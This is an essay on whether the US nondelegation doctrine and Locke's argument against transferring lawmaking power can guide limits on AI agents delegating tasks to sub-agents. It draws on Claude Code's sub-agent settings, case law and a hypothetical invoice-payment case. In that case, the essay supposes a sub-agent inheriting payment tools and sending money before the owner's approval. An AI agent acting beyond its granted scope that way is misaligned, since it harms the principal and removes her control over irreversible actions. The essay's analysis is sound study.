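# The US nondelegation doctrine as a model for limiting sub-delegation by AI agents

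## How AI agents hand on tasks, and the legal doctrine compared with it

An AI agent is a software system, built on an AI model, that plans and takes actions to carry out a task for someone. In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues distinguish agents from older software by how much the user leaves open: the user names a goal, and the agent chooses the means. An agent may choose to split its task and give parts of it to sub-agents, which take their instructions from it and not directly from the user. Sub-agents can sometimes delegate parts of their own work in the same way. The user may never have agreed to any of this delegation.

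Lawyers call this problem sub-delegation, which means passing on to a third party a power or task received from someone else. In US constitutional law, Congress receives its lawmaking power from the people, and the nondelegation doctrine limits what it may pass on. The philosopher John Locke argued for such a limit about a century before the Constitution.

### How an agent starts a sub-agent

An AI agent runs a language model in a loop. A program sends the model the task and a list of tools, such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. The model replies with a request to use one of them, and the program carries out the request and returns the result. This repeats until the task is done. If a product allows sub-agents, starting one is another tool on the list.

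Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the manual page for the company's coding agent Claude Code, describes how the agent hands tasks to sub-agents as of mid-2026. The main agent decides when a job suits a sub-agent, based on a short description of each kind. It then writes a message summarizing the job, and the sub-agent normally works from that message without seeing the user's conversation or the files the main agent has already read. Most sub-agents also load the project's standing instructions, but two built-in research sub-agents don't, so Anthropic advises users to restate any rule those two must follow. When the sub-agent finishes, it sends back a summary.

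Unless someone specifies a narrower list, a sub-agent inherits the main conversation's tools with a few exceptions, including the tool for asking the user a question. It also inherits permission settings, and if the user has turned off approval prompts for the main agent, nobody can turn them back on for the sub-agent alone. So by default, the sub-agent receives fewer instructions than the main agent but has about the same powers. Anthropic does set some firm limits. A sub-agent five levels down cannot start another, and no message from any agent counts as the user's approval of a pending permission request.

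Handing on tasks also raises a problem with credentials, which outside services check before they let a program in. O'Reilly's *Who Authorized That?* follows one credential down a chain. A person clicks "Allow", agent A receives a credential, A gives part of the job to B, and B starts C. Either B and C reuse the original credential, which gives them more access than their tasks require, or they have none and nobody can trace what they did. Engineers have designed permission systems to deal with these problems.

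Other products hand on tasks differently. In the Hermes agent from Nous Research, a handoff consists of a goal and a note of context. In the manual's example, the goal is to find out why some tests fail, and the context is one error message with a line number. By default, up to ten sub-agents can run at once. Forkast, a trade news site, describes a Google toolkit in which one agent can use another as a tool, and an OpenAI toolkit in which an agent can transfer an entire conversation to another agent. An agent that uses another as a tool gets the result back and can check it, but one that transfers the conversation may have no further part in it.

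### The invoice example

In a hypothetical case, a business owner asks an AI agent to check 40 supplier invoices and prepare payments of up to $20,000 in total, but to pay nothing before she approves. The agent starts a sub-agent and gives it the invoices to check. The sub-agent cannot tell whether some of the suppliers' bank details are genuine, so it calls an agent that an outside firm runs to verify such details.

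The owner is the principal, the person on whose behalf the others act and from whom they get their authority. The line from her to the outside firm's agent is a delegation chain. Each step at which one agent states a task to the next is a handoff, and this chain has two. Her instruction also set a scope, meaning the actions and resources a delegate is allowed to use. The scope covers reading the invoices and preparing payments up to the ceiling, but not paying until she approves. If any agent in the chain sends money before then, that is an unauthorized action, even if the invoice was correct.

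She said nothing at all about other agents.

### Work, authority and responsibility

In the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) insist that delegation involves assigning authority and responsibility as well as splitting up a task. An agent can hand on one without the other, and much confusion about sub-agents comes from treating authority and responsibility as the same thing.

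Work is the labour itself, such as comparing an invoice with a purchase order. The owner may not care much which agent does this, as long as the answer is right and her records stay private.

Authority is the power to do things that count as a person's own acts or that change her position, such as opening her bank records or transferring her money. A software tool that can prepare a payment may also be able to send one. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel on the same gap in human affairs, where people entrusted with a power could use it for more purposes than they are allowed to. If the checking sub-agent inherits the payment tool, it gains an ability it doesn't need for checking. The usual remedy is attenuation, which the Decentralized Identity Foundation's draft *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report* uses to mean that a delegate exercises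 only a limited part of the delegator's authority. Applied to a chain of delegations, attenuation means that no handoff may widen the scope it received. A handoff may pass on the same scope, but that misses a chance to narrow it.

In the law of agency, the US law on people who act for others, an agent who appoints a subagent stays responsible to the principal for what the subagent does, as Kolt explains. An AI agent cannot be held responsible in the way a human agent can. Cheong and colleagues point out that it has no assets, reputation or freedom to lose, so the threat of liability cannot deter it. Some person or company has to answer for the result instead, and a chain of agents makes it harder to tell which. Srinivasan (2026), writing for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, observes that AI agents typically select other agents while a task is running, so a developer may never have specified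 the outside systems its product ends up using. She argues that the chain of authorization breaks when a task passes from one provider's agent to another's. In the invoice case, the checking sub-agent, rather than the owner or the maker of her software, picked the outside firm halfway through the job.

Even careful definitions of delegation can shift between transferring a duty and transferring authority, although giving a stranger the duty to check invoices is very different from giving them the power to pay those invoices. *Overlaying Governance* (2026), a proposal for controlling what agents can access, starts from contract law, where a delegator transfers a *duty* to a delegate for the benefit of an "obligee" who is entitled to have it performed. It then applies that structure to agents that subdivide the *authority* a human gave them.

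### Congress, the agencies and the courts

The US Constitution rests on the authority of the people and gives Congress the power to make laws, the President the power to carry them out, and the courts the power to decide cases. Congress rarely settles every detail in a statute and leaves much of the detail to specialist executive agencies. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, has a broad mandate to protect the public and decides for itself which food additives are harmful enough to prohibit. Agency rules like these can bind the public much as a statute does. People affected by a rule can often argue in court that the agency went beyond its statute, or that Congress had no right to delegate so much power.

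Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress may not transfer its legislative power to another body. In practice, federal courts let Congress give an agency discretion as long as the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Coenen (2026) writes in *The Shaky Structural Foundations of the New Nondelegation Doctrine* that the doctrine has constrained Congress only minimally for most of its existence, but that the Supreme Court is now rethinking it. Congress already holds its power by delegation from the people, so the doctrine restricts a second delegation. For that reason, the legal scholar Gary Lawson prefers to call it the "non-subdelegation" principle, according to *Vindicating Nondelegation Doctrine*, an article on the Cato Institute's site.

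### What the comparison has to answer

In this analogy, the people correspond to the owner, Congress to her agent, and an agency to the checking sub-agent. May an AI agent pass on a task without its principal's consent? If so, how many times may the task be handed on, and which powers may go with it? Can a doctrine developed for Congress answer any of these questions?

Existing products settle the first two questions through default settings. Claude Code hands work on unless the user forbids it, which she can do by denying the agent the tool that starts sub-agents. Its limit on how far work can be handed on is five, a number unrelated to what any particular user agreed to. Under the law of agency, by contrast, an agent generally may not appoint a subagent, though there are exceptions.

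A flat ban on sub-delegation would be impractical, because an owner who has to approve every division of a reading job gains little from having an agent. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* adds that people work around unconditional bans, and recommends a stated policy on delegation and a record of each exception with its reason. That argument assumes that most people want to obey a policy that lets them do their jobs. Whether it applies to AI agents depends on how reliably they follow instructions, which would need to be measured.

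Sometimes the principal has settled in advance whether an agent may delegate. Tomašev and colleagues distinguish narrow tasks, which the delegate must carry out to strict specifications, from open-ended ones, where it may break up the objective and pursue its own sub-goals. They also describe assignments that consist entirely of finding others and giving them work. An agent with such an assignment may delegate, and an agent ordered to do everything itself may not; both cases are clear without a constitutional doctrine. The difficult case is when the principal hasn't said whether the agent may delegate, as with the invoice owner.

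### Who has drawn the comparison so far

Caputo (2025) makes the most direct use of the nondelegation doctrine for AI in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, but he asks which decisions about how to control AI systems people should leave to AI systems, not when an AI agent may sub-delegate a task. He draws on administrative law, the law that governs government agencies, because agencies know more about their fields than the legislators and judges who oversee them and can drift from the purposes Congress gave them. He thinks AI systems present the same two problems.

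Caputo takes from the nondelegation doctrine the lesson that a grant of power should be specific and limited, with guidance similar to an intelligible principle. A related rule requires Congress to be extremely explicit when it delegates on "major questions". By analogy, he suggests that some matters, such as the thresholds for critical AI risks and the military use of autonomous AI, might be off limits to AI or open to it only under close human direction. His other lessons come from elsewhere in administrative law. Agencies have to give their true reasons rather than plausible ones made up afterwards, which lets a court check their reasoning even where it cannot judge the decision itself. They also have to hear from the public before they make rules. Finally, he defends relying on someone else's expertise, because Congress would otherwise have to rebuild itself to do the agencies' work.

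Caputo applies these ideas to three cases. An AI system could propose the point at which a company must run a full safety evaluation, and an accountable human would accept or reject the proposal. It could also decide where to send a limited supply of red-teamers, the testers who probe a system for weaknesses, as long as it explains its decisions and a person approves any huge shift. The third case is rationing computing power among users, for which Caputo draws on the procedural rules that agencies follow when they distribute essential benefits.

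The first of these looks much like the invoice arrangement, in which software prepares and a human approves. But in all three cases a human institution delegates power directly to an AI system, and Caputo does not ask whether that system may hand the analysis to another. He borrows the doctrine's remedy, clear guidance, but does not need its premise that the delegator's own power came from somebody else, though that premise is the interesting part for sub-agents.

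Caputo calls his analysis preliminary and leaves actual decision rules to later work. He says that administrative law fits AI governance badly in many areas and notes that the Supreme Court is reconsidering foundational parts of that law. He also suggests that inspecting a model's internals and monitoring its written reasoning could give a fuller guarantee of legitimacy than human agencies offer, but this looks less certain than he allows. Cheong and colleagues argue that AI agents lack the insight into their own workings that a duty of disclosure depends on. If they are right, an agent's stated reasons are weak evidence of why it acted.

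Other writers have borrowed related ideas. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) applies the separation of powers to AI agents, with legislative, executive and judicial roles that software contracts enforce. This divides power among agents but does not settle how far down a chain it may be delegated. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) cites Locke and Thomas Hobbes, but only for the first step, in which a user delegates to her own agent. It treats an agent that visits a website for a user as in effect her tool, much like a browser. If that were entirely true, sub-delegation would hardly be a problem, since users don't need an account of their browser's components. The view is plausible for a sub-agent that reads invoices on the owner's own system, but much less so for the outside firm's agent, which she did not choose and whose operator she has never dealt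 with.

Searches up to early December 2026 found no work that applies the nondelegation doctrine directly to AI agents that delegate to sub-agents. Kolt comes nearest, asking when an AI agent should have authority to appoint a subagent, whether the subagent might be human, and whether it should report only to the agent that appointed it or also to the person at the top. He looks for answers in the law of agency but doubts that it can supply a comprehensive solution. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) also draws on this law, for the relation between a user and a single agent. Kolt cites the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, "a delegate cannot delegate", in support of the general rule against appointing subagents. The Supreme Court invoked a version of the same maxim in a 1928 nondelegation case, *J.W. Hampton, Jr. & Co. v. United States*, and remarked that this rule of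 agency law had found wider application in American constitutions than in private law.

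## Locke's argument that lawmaking power may not be handed on

The maxim that a delegate cannot delegate doesn't include a reason, but Locke supplied one in section 141 of his *Second Treatise* (1689), where he was arguing against absolute monarchy. American judges and scholars still quote the passage when they argue about whether Congress may delegate its lawmaking power.

The maxim has less history in American public law than its Latin wording suggests. Mortenson and Bagley, in *Delegation at the Founding* (2021), searched tens of thousands of pages from the Continental Congress, the drafting and ratification of the Constitution, and the first ten years of Congress, and did not find it. The earliest trace they found in American case reports is from a 1794 dispute over a horse that its keeper had sold twice. Any good case for the rule therefore has to rest on an argument like Locke's rather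 than on the maxim's history.

### What Locke wrote

In Locke's account, people without a government each judge their own disputes, and they form a society by giving up that right to a common authority. Whoever joins authorizes the legislature to make laws for them. Locke calls this legislature the supreme power, and in sections 134 to 142 he sets four limits on it. It may not rule arbitrarily over people's lives and fortunes. It must govern by published, standing laws, not by decrees made up for the occasion. It may not take property without consent. Finally, in section 141, Locke says it may not transfer its lawmaking power to anyone else.

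The limits rest on the same principle, that a power extends only as far as the people who gave it could give it, and only for the purpose they had in mind. Locke writes in section 135 that nobody can transfer more power than he has, and since nobody has arbitrary power over his own life, nobody can have given a legislature that power. He illustrates the limit of purpose with an army. A general may condemn a soldier to death for deserting his post but may not take a farthing of the soldier's money, because command exists to preserve the army and taking the money does not serve that purpose. A delegate's power can therefore be enormous and still not extend beyond the purpose for which it was granted.

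The argument in section 141 can be set out in four steps:

1. The legislature holds its power by delegation from the people.
2. A delegate holds only what the grant conveyed, and the people granted a power "only to make laws, and not to make legislators".
3. The people agreed to obey laws made by particular persons in particular forms, and nobody else's.
4. So only the people can place the lawmaking power in other hands.

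### How strong the premises are

The first premise supports the conclusion less than it seems to, because a power received from someone else can still be one that its holder may pass on. Locke thought so about executive power. Mortenson and Bagley quote section 151, where he describes lower magistrates as deriving their powers from the person who holds the supreme executive power. This is already a chain of two steps, and Locke does not object to it.

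Mortenson and Bagley also cite James Wilson, one of the Constitution's framers, who described representation as a chain that might have one link or several, as long as it stayed "sufficiently strong and discernible". They read this as approval of redelegation. Hamburger (2020), in *Delegating or Divesting?*, replies that Wilson was describing how the people's power first reaches the government. Wilson's wording supports Hamburger's reading, since the chain runs between the people and those they have entrusted with power. Wilson's condition would still be sensible for any delegation chain, and chains of AI agents often fail to meet it.

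The second premise matters more. It is a claim about what the people granted, and also a rule that if the grant is silent about a power, the legislature does not have it. Thomas Rutherforth, an eighteenth-century English jurist, found Locke's reasoning decisive but thought the people who gave the lawmaking power could also give a right to transfer it. On that view, Locke's ban is a default that the original grant can override. Mortenson and Bagley doubt that Locke meant this, but nothing in the second premise rules it out. If a delegate has whatever powers the grant conveyed, those can include the power to appoint others. Locke does think that some powers are impossible to give away, such as arbitrary power over one's own life, but the power to choose a second lawmaker is not obviously one of them.

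The third premise is a separate argument that would hold even if the terms of the grant were unclear. A law binds people because they accepted a particular lawmaker, so anyone else's rules do not bind them, however good those rules are. But hardly anyone alive has explicitly accepted a lawmaker, and Locke has to stretch the idea of consent to cover everyone else.

### Giving power away for good, or only lending it

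Locke's conclusion is also ambiguous. It might forbid a legislature to leave any real decision to others, or only to give up its power for good. Justice Neil Gorsuch quoted section 141 in his 2019 dissent in *Gundy v. United States*, where he called for stricter limits on what Congress may leave to agencies.

Mortenson and Bagley think he misread it. In their view, Locke uses "transfer" in the sense it then had in property law, to mean giving something up permanently, and "delegate" to mean handing over a power that the giver supervises and can take back. Section 141 would then forbid a legislature to give its power away permanently but still allow it to delegate that power. They support this reading by pointing to the views Locke was arguing against. The French theorist Jean Bodin had argued that a people could give its power to a sovereign completely, as an owner gives away a possession.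 In England, Francis Bacon had claimed that Parliament could validly enact that there should be no more parliaments and that the king should have its authority. Locke needed to show that no legislature could do that to the people who created it, and he was not worried about officials who fill in the gaps in a statute.

If this is right, Congress could break Locke's rule only with something like a law that gave all its power to the President forever. Mortenson and Bagley (2022) accept that consequence in *Delegation at the Founding*, a second essay that answers their critics. They write that such a rule "would bless all contemporary delegations".

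Locke does not use "transfer" as consistently as Mortenson and Bagley's reading requires. Wurman (2021), in *Nondelegation at the Founding*, points out that section 135 uses the word for the people's grant of power to the legislature, which Mortenson and Bagley themselves treat as revocable. This one loose use does not settle what the word means in section 141. Wurman also argues that a ban on permanent alienation would be empty, because no Congress can bind the next one. That is a good objection to adopting the rule for Congress but a weak one to reading Locke this way, because a lawyer of Bacon's standing had said that England's Parliament could abolish itself.

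Wurman is more persuasive on what "revocable" means in practice. To take a power back from the President, Congress has to pass a law, which the President can veto. Representative John Randolph raised this objection in 1803 to a law that gave President Jefferson complete power to make rules for the Louisiana Territory, because the President and a small minority of either house could together stop Congress from recovering that power. Wurman contrasts the President with committee staff, over whom Congress has total control and to whom it may perhaps delegate tasks. Hamburger likewise says that a delegated power is one the delegator can resume at will, as the Secretary of the Interior can with a subordinate and Congress can with its own Budget Office. So the critics also allow some delegation, and much of their disagreement with Mortenson and Bagley is about how much control the delegator has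 to keep.

Hamburger reads Locke more strictly than this concession suggests. He quotes Locke as saying that liberty in society means living under no legislative power except the one set up by consent, and that government dissolves from within when people whom society has not appointed take it upon themselves to make laws. Neither passage contains an exception for people to whom the legislature has temporarily delegated its power.

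Hamburger's historical example is the Septennial Act of 1716, by which a Parliament elected for three years extended its own term to seven. An opponent named John Snell quoted section 141 against it, even though, as Hamburger notes, Parliament could still have reversed itself until the three years ran out. This shows that an early reader did not confine Locke's rule to permanent transfers. The Act is an odd case of delegation, however, because Parliament handed its power only to its future self. Snell's complaint fits the second premise better, because the members had a power to make laws and were using it to make themselves legislators.

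Hamburger is more persuasive about the third premise. People who agreed to obey one lawmaker have not agreed to obey a second one merely because the first can dismiss the second. But section 134 supports a reply. Locke there denies the force of law to any edict that lacks the legislature's "sanction", and a regulation that an agency issues under a statute arguably has that sanction. Mortenson and Bagley similarly argue that the same act can be lawmaking for the official who issues the rule and execution for the legislature whose instructions the official is following. The disagreement depends on whether a standing power to cancel someone else's rule amounts to making it, which Locke doesn't address.

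American scholars care about this because many judges now try to apply the Constitution as people understood it when they ratified it. Mortenson and Bagley argue that the founding generation had no nondelegation doctrine at all, since the First Congress passed dozens of laws giving officials wide discretion and met no meaningful objection on that ground. Hamburger answers that none of their early examples shows the executive making binding nationwide rules on domestic matters. Wurman points to later debates in which members of Congress did object, such as the 1791 debate over letting the President choose the routes of post roads. He finds probably only one statement on the other side, which he calls vague, in which Representative Benjamin Bourne said that Congress could establish the roads "by themselves or by any other person, which amounts to the same thing".

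Bourne's remark may be vague, but it expresses the view that Locke rejects. According to this view, it doesn't matter who does a job as long as the body with the right to do it arranged for them to do it. This is the natural view to take of much of the work that people give to AI agents.

### Discretion without a law

Section 141 cannot be a ban on leaving things to other people's judgment, because Locke defends doing so in a later chapter, on what he calls prerogative. He argues that lawmakers cannot foresee everything, and that an assembly is often not sitting and is usually too large and slow to deal with emergencies. The executive must therefore be free to act for the public good where the law is silent, and sometimes even against the law. Locke's example is pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire from spreading.

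This rules out the strictest reading but doesn't prove Mortenson and Bagley right. Prerogative is a power to act in particular cases, not to lay down general rules for everyone, and the legislature doesn't hand it over. It is consistent to let the executive demolish a house during a fire while forbidding the legislature to let the executive write the building code. The text best fits a position between the two camps, in which Locke accepted wide discretion in carrying out government, including discretion passed down through layers of officials, but treated making binding law as a special case.

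In *Nondelegation Blues*, Hamburger (2023) proposes a working version of that position for the United States. Only Congress could make rules that bind the public, but agencies could draft those rules and send them to Congress to enact. Some decisions, such as rules about who receives a government benefit, would not need Congress to enact them. Either Congress or the executive could make these because, in Hamburger's terms, the two branches' powers are separate but what they may do under those powers sometimes overlaps.

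### What consent means in Locke

For Locke, people consent mostly to a form of government rather than to each of its acts. A person who joins a society authorizes its legislature, and from then on the consent of the majority, or of its representatives, counts as that person's own, even for taxes. Locke quotes the theologian Richard Hooker, who held that a society's past consent binds its members until the society revokes it by a similarly universal agreement. Near the end of the book, Locke adds that once the people have placed the lawmaking power in an assembly and its successors, that power does not return to them while that government lasts, unless they set a time limit or the rulers forfeit it by misconduct.

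A legislature that wonders whether it may pass on its power cannot easily ask the people who granted it. Even in the United States, which has a procedure for changing its Constitution, an amendment normally needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and then three-quarters of the states. The legislature has to guess what an old grant meant, and it has an interest in guessing in its own favor, so it makes sense to presume that it may not pass on its power.

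The owner in the invoice example can answer her agent's questions in seconds. A strict default against sub-delegation is less of a burden for her than for a nation, because she can quickly lift it when it gets in the way. Her agent also has less excuse for guessing what she wants or for claiming something like prerogative. Locke allowed the executive to improvise partly because the legislature was away or too slow. That reason is weaker for an agent that brings in outside help to deal with an unforeseen problem with the suppliers' bank details, since the owner may be available to ask.

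Locke's ban makes up for the difficulty of asking the people again. Where asking is easy, a duty to ask can serve much of the same purpose, so none of this supports a flat ban on sub-delegation by agents. But answering a separate question about each of 40 invoices takes up the morning, and a user who has approved 30 requests in a row may not read the next one. Sub-agents may also be unable to ask the user directly, as in Claude Code, so the question has to go back through the agent that started them.

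The owner may already have consented by using a product that starts sub-agents unless she forbids it. Locke accepts tacit consent in some settings, but in section 94 he describes how it can go wrong. He supposes that early peoples let power pass to one good man without any formal grant, relying only on his uprightness and wisdom to protect them. That power later passed to successors "of another stamp", and the people found their property insecure and could not feel safe until they had placed lawmaking in an assembly. An owner who has used the same agent for a year has similar grounds for trusting it, but those grounds don't extend to the outside firm's agent.

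### The premises applied to the invoices

The first premise applies to AI agents. A people and its grant of power may be fictions, but the owner is a real person who gave an actual instruction, and her agent has only the authority over her money that she gave it. Section 135 also applies, since attenuation follows from the principle that nobody can transfer more power than he has. An agent that may only prepare payments cannot give a sub-agent the right to send them, even if its software allows it.

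The second premise holds unless the owner says otherwise. She did not mention other agents in her instruction, which, read as Locke reads the people's grant, gives no power to appoint them. But she could write a different instruction, just as Rutherforth thought a people could make a different grant, and one sentence allowing sub-agents to read and compare documents would settle most of the question.

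Whether the third premise applies depends on whether she chose this agent or only a result. She seems to have done some of each. For comparing an invoice with a purchase order, she chose a result, and it would be strange for her to object that a different copy of the same model did the comparing. But she gave access to her bank records to a particular product, presumably after some thought about who made it, and a stranger's promise to produce the same result would not have been enough. She gave nobody the final decision to pay. Locke's phrase about laws made "by such men, and in such forms" fits her approval step rather well, because she agreed that money would leave her account only after she had said yes. Hamburger's arrangement for agencies is similar, in that agencies draft rules and Congress enacts them.

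So the premise applies to only some of her powers. Locke, by contrast, treats the lawmaking power as a single thing that a legislature either keeps or transfers.

On Mortenson and Bagley's reading, starting a sub-agent is not a transfer as long as the first agent keeps its own role and can stop the second. It probably isn't one on the critics' test either if the sub-agent runs inside the owner's own software, where it resembles the committee staff whom Congress fully controls. The outside firm's agent is harder to classify, because the owner's agent can stop calling it at any time but cannot take back the bank details the firm has already seen. Transferring an entire conversation to another agent comes closest to alienation, because the first agent may no longer be able to take anything back.

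Being able to revoke a delegation also protects people less when the delegate acts quickly. Congress can still do some good by repealing a bad regulation after a year. But if a sub-agent sends $20,000 to a fraudulent account, stopping it a minute later doesn't bring the money back. A right to revoke helps only with acts that someone can notice in time or undo afterwards, which is a reason to care more about which powers an agent hands on than about whether it can later withdraw them.

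Locke's rule is so strict because a law binds everyone in the country, including people who voted against the legislature and people born long after anyone consented to it. They cannot easily leave, and if the legislature appoints a substitute, they have to obey someone they had no part in choosing. This reason does not carry over to AI agents. An agent's acts mainly affect the person who engaged it, and she can stop using it at any time. Its sub-agents make no rules that she has to obey. If they exceed their authority, they still wrong her, but the wrong is more like an employee lending out the office keys than a legislature handing over its power to make laws.

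Locke's argument protects people who delegate a power from what their delegates do with it. Unlike her, the suppliers delegated nothing, so the argument does not cover them, even though software they never used chose to send their bank details to a firm they may never have heard of.

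## The courts' test of an intelligible principle

American courts still state a rule like Locke's, but they apply it leniently. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), Justice Elena Kagan wrote for a six-justice Supreme Court majority that legislative power belongs to Congress alone. The Court still upheld a broad grant of discretion to an agency because the statute contained an intelligible principle.

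A court applying this test checks whether the statute states the general policy the agency must pursue and the limits of its authority. Judges have also asked whether the statute's standards are clear enough for courts and the public to tell if the agency has followed them. The more power Congress grants, the more guidance it must give. For example, it can give an agency very little guidance on how to define a "country elevator" (a kind of grain store), but it must give much more for rules that affect the whole national economy.

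### How the test developed

In *Wayman v. Southard* (1825), Chief Justice John Marshall reasoned that Congress could let federal courts change the procedures for enforcing their judgments. He distinguished important subjects, which the legislature must regulate entirely by itself, from less important ones, where it may make a general provision and let others "fill up the details". He admitted that nobody had drawn the line between them exactly.

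The phrase "intelligible principle" comes from *J.W. Hampton* (1928), which concerned the important subject of tariffs. A law required the President to adjust import duties so that they made up the difference between production costs at home and abroad. President Coolidge raised the duty on a chemical, barium dioxide, from four cents a pound to six, and an importer objected. The Court upheld the law because Congress had chosen the aim and left the President to work out the rate.

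Two statutory provisions failed the test in 1935. The one in *Panama Refining Co. v. Ryan* let the President ban certain shipments of oil. Its subject was narrow, but it contained no policy and no criterion for when to impose a ban. The one in *A.L.A. Schechter Poultry Corp. v. United States* let him approve "codes of fair competition" for industries throughout the country. It offered little guidance beyond the aims of rehabilitating and expanding the economy, which were so wide that they ruled out almost nothing.

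The Court has never struck down another statute on this ground. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), an unsigned case note in the *Harvard Law Review*, calls the doctrine "remarkably lax", and the phrases the Court has accepted support that description. Congress may tell an agency to regulate in the "public interest" or to set "just and reasonable" rates. Such phrases mean little by themselves, so judges use the rest of the statute to interpret them.

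In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Supreme Court rejected the idea that an agency can cure an overly broad grant of power by using only some of it, a point that matters for AI agents. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had to set air quality standards at the level "requisite to protect the public health". A lower court found this too loose but invited the agency to save the law by adopting a narrower reading of its powers. The Supreme Court upheld the law because it took "requisite" to mean neither more nor less than necessary. But Justice Antonin Scalia rejected the lower court's remedy because deciding how much of the power to use is itself an exercise of the power that Congress should have kept.

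### "Sufficient" as a floor and a ceiling

*Consumers' Research* concerned a fund that subsidizes phone and internet services for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecommunications carriers pay for the fund, and every quarter the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets their contribution as a percentage of revenue (25.2% in early 2022). The statute sets no maximum and tells the FCC to collect what is "sufficient" for the programs. The nonprofit Consumers' Research argued that these payments were taxes and that Congress may not let an agency raise taxes without a numeric cap, a fixed rate or something equivalent. The case raised a separate question about a private company that helps run the fund.

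Kagan held that "sufficient" sets both a floor and a ceiling. A friend asked to order sufficient food for five people has not followed instructions if 500 boxes of pizza arrive. Because an amount can be sufficient only for some purpose, Kagan also had to show that Congress had defined the programs. She found that Congress had named the people they serve and limited the services they cover to those that are affordable, essential to education, health or safety, and already used by most residential customers.

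She gave several reasons for refusing to require a numeric limit. The Court had already rejected a special rule for taxes in *J.W. Hampton* and again in 1989. Congress has also let many agencies, including the Federal Reserve and the insurer of bank deposits, raise money without such a limit, and a new rule would put those laws in doubt. She also described a hypothetical law that lets the FCC collect up to $5 trillion. If the Court required a cap, that law would pass even though it leaves the agency free to do almost anything, and a law with tight limits expressed in words would fail.

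The $5 trillion example shows that a cap alone isn't enough, but it doesn't rule out requiring Congress to supply both a cap and a policy. The case against requiring both depends on precedent and on the number of laws at risk. Justice Gorsuch, dissenting with Justices Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, thought taxation important enough to justify the disruption. He also accused the majority of rewriting the statute, which tells the FCC to "consider" criteria that Kagan treated as compulsory.

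The two sides also disagreed about whether the ceiling had worked. Kagan compared inflation-adjusted charges of $7.4 billion in 1999 with $8.4 billion in 2024. Gorsuch started from 1998 and found that spending had nearly doubled. Kagan's starting year is fairer because some of the programs were only getting started in 1998. But steady spending doesn't show that the ceiling worked, because the FCC might have behaved the same way under a looser law.

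### Rival tests

The Court came closest to adopting a stricter test in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register and left the Attorney General to specify how this applied to about half a million people convicted before the law passed. Kagan, writing for four justices, read the law as requiring the Attorney General to register them as soon as feasible, which easily satisfied the intelligible principle test. Gorsuch, dissenting, thought Congress had left the Attorney General to decide the policy. He would let Congress leave others to fill in the details once it has made the policy decisions about private conduct, make a rule depend on facts that the executive finds, and give the other branches work that isn't legislative.

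This test is hard to apply because nobody has found a reliable way to tell a policy decision from a detail, a problem Marshall also faced in 1825. Kagan warned that if the registration law was invalid, most of the government was too. *What FCC v. Consumers' Research Means for the Future of the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2025), a post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's Notice & Comment blog, reported that after *Gundy* one could count five and perhaps six justices willing to replace the old test. By 2025 only three were still calling for a stricter one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who had seemed open to a change, suggested that the old test may have lasted because it is hard to agree on a workable alternative.

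Courts have partly filled the gap with the major questions doctrine, which requires Congress to be explicit when it delegates a power of great economic or political importance. If it isn't, the statute survives, but courts read it as giving officials less power. The Supreme Court used the doctrine to block a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

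*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court's tariff ruling of February 2026, shows both how useful the major questions doctrine is and how little the justices agree about it. A 1977 emergency law lets the President "regulate" the "importation" of foreign property. President Trump relied on those words to impose tariffs on imports from almost every country, at one point bringing the total rate on most Chinese goods to 145%. Six justices held that the law did not authorize any tariffs. Chief Justice John Roberts relied partly on the doctrine, but only Gorsuch and Justice Amy Coney Barrett joined that part of his opinion. Kagan and two others reached the same result by ordinary statutory interpretation. The three dissenters had all applied the doctrine in earlier cases.

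Kagan objected in 2022 that the major questions doctrine had appeared as if by magic and kept Congress from giving important work to expert agencies. Gorsuch answered in the tariff case that courts in private-law cases have long read grants of power strictly. In 1841, for example, an English court held that the manager of a mine could not borrow money on the owner's credit without express authority, even in an emergency. Gorsuch calls this approach "pro-principal" because it protects people who write broad instructions from agents who exploit them. His history is a good answer to the charge of novelty, but it doesn't help much with deciding what counts as major, and the split among the doctrine's supporters suggests that this is hard.

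Another proposal is to ban Congress from delegating the power to make coercive rules, meaning rules that bind the public. In Hamburger's version, agencies draft such rules and Congress enacts them. Berry's *Congress Can't Delegate Away Its Power to Define Crimes* (2026) argues for a limit on delegating the power to create crimes. This limit is easier to defend than a general distinction between policy and detail, because people who break criminal rules risk prison. The obvious objection is that it would create too much work for Congress. The law firm Epstein Becker Green's *What the Most Important Separate Opinion of the October 2025 Term Means* reports an estimate, cited by Gorsuch, that the government may be able to enforce more than 300,000 federal regulations through criminal penalties. Congress would have to enact those rules itself or give up the penalties. A ban on coercive rules would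 also miss some serious harms, since a rule that ends someone's disability benefits can hurt them more than a fine.

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule reject the premise of all these tests in *Interring the Nondelegation Doctrine* (2002). In their view, Congress would delegate legislative power only if it let outsiders do something like vote on bills. An official who makes rules under a statute is carrying out that statute, however vague it is. This view explains why courts almost never find a violation. But it also implies that a law letting the President make any rule on any subject would be an ordinary law for the President to execute, which is hard to accept if the ban on delegation is supposed to restrict Congress at all.

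### The position in 2026

The recent record gives only modest support to Coenen's description of the Court as rethinking the doctrine. On June 22, 2026, the justices refused to hear a challenge to an EPA rule on refrigerant chemicals. Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court rebuffs bid to curb EPA climate authority* that the challengers had invoked the nondelegation doctrine against the way the EPA divides production and consumption of the chemicals among companies. The Court gave no reasons, so the refusal doesn't settle whether the rule was valid, but the Court did pass up a chance to change the test.

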